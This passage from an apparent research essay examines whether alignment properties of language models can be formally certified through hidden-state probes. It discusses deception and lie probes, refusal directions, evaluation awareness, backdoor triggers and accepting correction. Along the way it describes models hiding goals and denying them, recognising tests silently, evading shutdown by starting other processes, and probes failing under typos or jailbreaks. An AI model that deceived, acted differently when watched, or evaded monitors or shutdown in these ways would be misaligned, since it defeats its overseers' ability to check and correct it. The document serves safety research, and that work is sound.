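The first major result concerns networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that carries means, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For a network of width $n$, the method is about $n$ times faster than sampling at the same accuracy, although it scales worse with depth. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much computation as $N$ random runs, it could also sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%.

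The method describes the distribution of activations at every layer, so it could in principle estimate how often a probe's score crosses a threshold. It does not yet work on trained networks, in which particular higher-order correlations can become important. ARC suspects the algorithm will need extra information about which correlations to track, and is still looking for a way to produce it during training.

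In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, writes that the programme depends on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than an even chance, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

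### What AI labour changes

AI systems now do proof and verification work at scale, so the labour of writing proofs by hand may soon matter much less. For example, Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck scored 2,279 points against 2,344 for α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research, and the organisers counted none of its main-track results as incorrect. An older tool from the same group, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a graphics processor and entered about half as many benchmarks.

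Vibecheck's developers had experience with verifiers, so its success doesn't show that a coding model could do the same without expert guidance. The tool combines mostly familiar techniques, such as bound propagation, zonotopes, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, and its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver as possibly new. AI greatly reduced the time needed to build a strong verifier, but the best tools still use bound propagation with branch and bound, as they did the year before.

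For large models, finding a proof is a separate problem from whether a short one exists. Let $L(b)$ be the length of the shortest proof that a property holds on at least a share $b$ of inputs. The model and the property determine $L(b)$, so a person or an AI system that gets better at searching can find proofs closer to this length, but never shorter. A compact proof's length is also its running time. If the shortest useful proof takes $10^{40}$ operations, nobody can run it, even if a person or an AI system finds it.

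Nobody knows $L(b)$ for a language model, however, and AI could help find it. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on their small models, but their proofs give only upper bounds on the length of the shortest one. Larger models may lack such proofs partly because few people have tried to write them. A large automated search could overturn ARC's pessimism by finding a short proof. If it found none, that would be some evidence for ARC's view, but not conclusive.

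Some obstacles are partly a matter of labour and partly a matter of mathematics. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Daggitt (2025) considers proving properties of neural networks directly in such a system infeasible, because networks are massive and have no meaningful parts to reason about separately. Daggitt (2026) adds that just writing down a network may crash the software. Better engineering, which AI can speed up, might fix the crashes. The two-part design of compact proofs also avoids much of the problem, because the theorem holds for any weights and an ordinary program processes the actual ones. Finding meaningful parts is a task for interpretability research, which can succeed only to the extent that the model has them.

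AI-written proofs are easier to trust than AI-written heuristic explanations. If an AI system writes a formal proof, a small checking program can confirm every step, even if the system is unreliable or potentially deceptive. ARC also plans to automate much of its research with AI, but it does not require its explanations to be checkable. Users would have to trust the process that produced the explanations or test their estimates against samples, which are of little use for very rare events.

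AI labour could reduce $L(b)$ itself in one way, by changing the model. Coding models could test many architectures and training methods, or rebuild parts of a network as explicit rules, and keep the versions that have short proofs. As with Somani's quotation circuit, the proof would cover only the rebuilt model.

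## Which alignment properties can be written as hidden-state predicates

Even if a verifier needed little compute to prove any hidden-state predicate about any language model, it would still prove only the formula it was given. Whether the proof shows that the model is safe depends on how that formula relates to harmful behaviour, which the verifier doesn't check.

### From a certificate to a safe model

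Take a certificate that a deception probe stays below its threshold on every input in a set $X$. To conclude that the model will not deceive its users, one needs four premises:

1. Deceiving corresponds to some set $B$ of hidden states.
2. The probe identifies $B$, in the sense that it fires on every state in that set.
3. $X$ contains every input that matters.
4. The model cannot deceive anyone without passing through $B$.

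The conclusion then follows by contradiction. If the model deceived a user on some input that matters, its hidden state would enter $B$, the probe would fire, and the certificate would be false. This argument fails if the probe misses some cases of deception, because the model could then deceive a user while the certificate remained true. False alarms on harmless prompts in $X$ only make the certificate harder to obtain.

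Perhaps no set of hidden states corresponds to deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the analogy of a chess program that may often play a particular tactic without having any internal feature for it, because its search through possible moves produces each instance separately. They don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but deceptions might likewise lack a common internal cause.

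For conditions on the output, a set $B$ always exists. The stream vectors at a layer determine the model's next-token probabilities, so $B$ can be all the vectors that lead to a forbidden output. But this set may be as complicated as the rest of the model, and then it is harder to identify because no simple probe describes it.

Identifying the set is harder than test scores suggest. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts from the hidden state at the end of the user's message. With a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious ones. They then added about three typing errors to each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark, and the share caught fell to 85.4%. A mistyped letter rotated the hidden state at that token by 43°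 to 56° on average, and most of the effect faded within about ten tokens. Because the probe read the last token, errors near the end of a message did the most damage.

David and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.6 points by appending a short fixed text to each message and reading the hidden state there. Unfamiliar data caused a larger problem. On datasets left out of training, even without typing errors, five probe designs had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92, compared with 0.998 for the linear probe on familiar data. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives a likely reason for such drops. If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, many directions fit the examples, and a lie probe that is nearly perfect on familiar data can do worse than chance elsewhere. Activation monitors can also fail under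 optimisation pressure.

More varied training data and lower thresholds reduce misses, but neither establishes that the probe fires on every state in $B$, because test scores are averages over collected examples.

Choosing the inputs is also difficult, because an embedding ball around one prompt leaves out nearly everything a deployed agent reads, including web pages, files and long conversations. One answer is to restrict the system instead of extending the proof. If surrounding software accepts only forms with ten fields of eight options each, there are about a billion possible inputs, and $X$ can contain them all. However, this gives up much of what people want from a language model. Some kinds of variation are easy to list even for free text. A message of 100 letters, with five neighbouring keys for each letter, has 500 variants with one mistyped letter and about 124,000 with two. One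 could run the probe on all of them without a verifier.

Finally, the model may produce the harmful behaviour through a different mechanism. Somani's rebuilt GPT-2 still closed most quotations correctly after he deleted the heads that were supposed to close them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it, so a direction that reveals deception may not produce it.

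A verifier could in principle rule out other routes. With $H$ for the stream vectors at the probe's layer, $G$ for the rest of the model and $Q$ for a condition on the output, the claim is

$$\forall H \in A:\ s(h) < \tau \Rightarrow Q(G(H))$$

If this holds on a region $A$ that contains all reachable activations, the model cannot violate $Q$ unless the probe fires. But $Q$ has to be a formula about outputs. People can write such a formula for a behaviour like issuing a particular command, but nobody can write one for deception, which is why a probe was needed. For deception, this premise therefore has to rest on experiments.

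### Refusing harmful requests

A developer might want a proof that a chat model refuses every harmful request. Researchers already have a simple measure of refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) records the hidden states at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, and takes the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}\|}$$

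The property would then be that $r \cdot h(x)$ exceeds some level $\rho$ for every harmful request $x$. The set of harmful requests has no formula, however. The guardrail study used 10,000 toxic examples as a stand-in for it. A second probe, $s_{\text{harm}}$, avoids the need to define harm in terms of text:

$$\forall x \in X:\ s_{\text{harm}}(h(x)) > \tau \Rightarrow r \cdot h(x) > \rho$$

With two linear probes, a violation is a pair of linear inequalities, so the formula is easy to give to a verifier. The formula also rules out a failure that has been found in real models. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in 2024. A year later, Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction and found that, under some jailbreaks, a model can still represent a request as harmful but no longer refuse it.

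Both probes are still proxies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computes a separate direction for each of eleven groups of prompts that a model might decline, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of 53° to 66°. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the groups unrelated to safety. A low value of $r \cdot h$ therefore doesn't mean that the model will comply.

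The evidence is better for the opposite inference, from a high value to a refusal, which is the one the formula relies on. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the directions strongly enough made the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. This suggests that the formula would be meaningful with a large enough $\rho$, although artificially adding a direction is not the same as a prompt producing a high value.

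### Ignoring signs of being watched

Computer security has a formula for independence from a piece of information, called non-interference. In the version given by *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022), any two runs of a program that agree on the public inputs must produce the same observable output, whatever the secret inputs are. Signs of being watched can take the place of the secret. Let $R(x, x')$ mean that two prompts differ only in such signs, and let $F$ give the next-token probabilities:

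$$\forall x, x' \in X:\ R(x, x') \Rightarrow \|F(x) - F(x')\| \le \delta$$

The formula compares probabilities because two sampled texts can differ by chance even when the prompts are identical.

Non-interference is a relation between two runs, so a verifier can analyse two copies of the network as a single network, as in the proofs about circuits. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) calls this self-composition. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), any existing tool that can decide whether two ReLU networks compute the same function can also decide non-interference, once the query is translated.

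If the signs are on a list, such as a banner that announces a test or the name of an evaluation company, the formula expresses the property exactly. But a model can treat many other things as signs. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes that it is being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. When a system prompt told the model that it belonged to the model family that does this, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU exam questions, 14.8% of answers to real users and 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Removing what makes an exam question look like one would change the question itself.

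One could instead look for the recognition itself. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, averaged the difference in hidden states over 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. With the resulting direction $v$, independence becomes a condition on the later layers:

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall |\alpha| \le a:\ \|G(H(x) + \alpha v) - G(H(x))\| \le \delta$$

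Here $\alpha v$ is added to the stream vector at every position. The formula is only as good as $v$, and the evidence on $v$ is mixed. At the best layer, $v$ separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. But a prompt's score correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned being tested (below 0.19 at every layer).

A model's statements are a poor standard for judging a probe, because the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Their § symbol labels each answer without this problem. They used it to test ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate hidden states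 into vocabulary words, and a second model that answers questions about hidden states. None consistently did better than chance. All of these methods came from the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed the hidden states they were designed to read. Even so, separating two datasets is evidently much easier than detecting whether a model recognises a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes more broadly that there is no reliable one-to-one mapping between a model's internal picture of its situation, what it says about it and how it acts.

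### Containing no hidden trigger

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) defines a backdoored language model $\tilde f$ by comparison with the model $f$ that it is supposed to be. The two behave alike on every prompt without the trigger and differ when the trigger is present. To say that there is no trigger, one would write

$$\forall x:\ \tilde f(x) \approx f(x)$$

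For an ordinary language model, nobody has a reference model $f$. An earlier version from a trusted source might serve as $f$, but then every intended improvement would count as a violation.

The property becomes exact if one can name the behaviour that a trigger might cause. Suppose an agent makes payments by producing a token $p$. The final normalised stream vector $z(x)$ determines the scores of all tokens through the rows $u_k$ of the output matrix, so a condition on the output is also a hidden-state predicate:

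$$\forall x \in X:\ \max_{k \ne p} u_k \cdot z(x) > u_p \cdot z(x)$$

If this holds for all prompts, no trigger can make the payment token the model's top choice. The property also rules out legitimate payments, so it suits only behaviours that are never acceptable. Current verifiers are far from able to cover all prompts. There may also be a limit on what any efficient verifier can achieve, because under the strongest definition that *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes, no efficient procedure can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights.

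### Not deceiving anyone

As a formula, this is among the simplest of the six properties. With a deception probe $d$, it reads

$$\forall x \in X:\ d(h(x)) < \tau$$

It is hard to say what $d$ should detect. Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples with reliable labels. A model that learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead, without aiming to change what Alice believes. Researchers often obtain lies by placing a model in a fictional scenario, and the model may treat this as a request to play a character. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

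Whether a run counts as deception depends partly on what the model would do in other runs, because telling a strategy from a reflex requires varying the situation and seeing how the behaviour changes. A predicate on the hidden states from a single run can therefore track deception only indirectly.

Knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, are a narrower target that avoids some of these problems. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) trains probes to detect them. A model counts as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model states it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without believing it. Almost all of the 163,016 transcripts in the dataset rely on the first criterion. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly pursue a side task, the best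 probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that reads only the agent's actions. The probes' scores were still rising when the training data ran out.

These results make it much more plausible that falsehoods have something in common inside a model, but they don't provide the containment that a certificate needs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), for example, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs of a Gemini agent. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and with one that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%. About four in five runs with falsification would therefore satisfy the predicate "the score is below the stricter threshold", so even a correct certificate for that predicate would give little assurance against falsification.

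The label may also depend on which character the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally towards users on a free plan. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers. The model gave free-plan users the same denial, and the probe flagged 2% of those. Perhaps the free-plan character sincerely "believes" that it has no such goal, in which case the probe is right. A developer who wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal would still get the wrong answer, and that answer would be certified if the input set covered only the free plan.

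### Saying what it believes

Honesty requires a comparison between a model's statement and its belief. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define it for a question about some fact $Y$. If $o$ is what the model observes and $\Pr_A$ stands for the model's own probabilities, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } y'$$

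The answer is truthful when $Y$ really equals $y$. A mistaken model can therefore be honest without being truthful. For a hidden-state predicate, one needs a function $b$ that recovers these probabilities from the hidden state:

$$\forall x \in X:\ \mathrm{answer}(x) = \arg\max_y\, b_y(h(x))$$

If $b$ is a simple probe, this is a reasonable query. Finding the right $b$ is an instance of the problem Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts that they contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human would conclude from limited evidence.

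Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using only code they can check. A model that reports whether the code works and a model that predicts the engineers' verdict (a simulator) will give identical answers throughout training. They differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineers to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. If the evaluator never errs during training but would err on other inputs, and training does not favor one model over another that performs equally well, training may produce a simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model ends up as a simulator.

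The theorem covers training that depends only on the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues leave the use of interpretability to future work, so the result might not apply to a probe. But a probe trained on the engineers' labels has the same ambiguity. It is useful for a language model to represent both whether a piece of code works and what people would say about it, and the labels fit both representations. If the probe learns the second, even a perfect certificate would only establish what the engineers would say about the code.

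Evidence against the pessimistic reading comes from cases where the text doesn't show whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. One denial is true and the other is a lie, but the transcripts have the same structure once the reasoning is removed. Their probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%, which a probe that tracked only what a reader would conclude from the text could not do. Across eight fine-tuned models, the results ranged from 63% to 99.7%. A much simpler measure compares how probable an admission and a denial are when someone asks the model whether it answered truthfully. This measure did about as well, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. Researchers planted all of the facts in these tests. It is harder to test whether probes can recover knowledge that no human has, because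 nobody can supply the labels.

Some researchers doubt that language models have stable beliefs, but this can be tested through behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in another. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, the decision should not help predict the true state once the probability is known. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many of its answers and compares it with a single stated probability. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. Capable models therefore seem to have something that can be called belief, at least on questions of this kind. This supports the existence of a suitable $b$ but does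 not identify it.

### Accepting correction over long tasks

An agent accepts correction if it changes course when an authorised person tells it to, however far it has progressed. Let $x_n$ be the text after $n$ steps, $C$ the condition that the text contains such an instruction, and $Q$ the condition that the model follows it over the next $k$ steps:

$$\forall x_0 \in X,\ \forall n \le N:\ C(x_n) \Rightarrow Q(x_{n+1}, \dots, x_{n+k})$$

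A narrow version of the property can be stated exactly. For instance, $C$ could mean that a stop command has just arrived, and $Q$ that the next action is to shut down. But the agent might shut down after starting another process that continues the task. Whether it did so depends on files, servers and other programs, and the hidden states contain at most the model's representation of these.

Each step adds tool results and people's replies to the text, so the weights alone do not determine $x_{n+1}$. A formula for the full property must describe everything that could send text to the agent and everything the agent could change, which no predicate on hidden states does.

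Correction can also mean retraining, and a certificate for the old weights does not apply to the new ones. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a certified property will still hold after a system next modifies itself. For a particular update, though, a developer can rerun the verifier.

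The table collects the verdicts.

| Property | Can it be written as a hidden-state predicate? | What the formula leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests trigger refusal | Only through a proxy | Whether two probe directions capture harm and refusal |
| Behaviour does not depend on signs of being watched | Exactly for listed signs, as a relation between two runs; otherwise through a proxy | Signs that nobody listed |
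| No prompt contains a hidden trigger | Exactly for a named output that is never acceptable; otherwise through a proxy | Harmful behaviour that nobody named |
| The model does not deceive | Only through a proxy | What counts as deception, and for which character |
| Its statements match its beliefs | Only through a proxy | Whether the probe recovers the model's belief or a human's |
| It accepts correction over long tasks | Not at all, except for narrow fragments | The environment in which the agent acts |

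### Specifying the world instead

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines safety in terms of a system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may also be an upper bound on the probability of harm. Acceptance of correction can be written as a complete formula in this framework, because the world model can include the operator, the stop command and the other machines.

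Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide high confidence. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. As a precedent for using theory, the paper cites bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is fair for physical loads, which engineers can model well, but weaker for the effects of a text on its readers. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once.

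Critics object that a proof applies only to the world model, not to the world. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they will never crash, although such proofs would be very valuable. The objection is strongest for living things, since proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. Supporters answer that engineers can choose narrower targets and design systems to make proofs possible. A DNA synthesiser might provably refuse to make the pathogens on a list, and a computer chip might provably keep its cryptographic keys secret. An untrusted AI system could supply such designs along with checkable proofs. This is a good answer for infrastructure, but it doesn't establish that a language model will behave well in open-ended conversation, which is where people turn to hidden states.

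In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that model weights are intractable for verifiers even at a few billion parameters, and that conclusions are irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. The first claim fits the evidence so far, but the second goes too far. A certificate proved over real numbers still holds for the deployed network if its margin exceeds the rounding error, although proving such a margin for a deep model would be difficult.

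Hatfield-Dodds also objects in the talk that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody must then show that the world model is accurate, and would rather spend the effort analysing specific threats directly. The same objection applies to hidden-state certificates. They need no world model, but somebody must show that the probe tracks the property. For deception and honesty, that is currently an empirical question, and the results are uneven.

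Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified tools could replace general AI systems, because machine learning outperforms explicit software at many tasks, and because a simple loop that queries a tool for the next action turns the tool into an agent. He still supports verification as one approach among several. For the properties in the table that have exact formulas, though, there is a simpler alternative. If an agent must never issue a certain command, ordinary software between the agent and the outside world can block that command without any proof about the model. A certificate would be worth the effort mainly where no such software can intervene, for example when other people run the model on their own machines.
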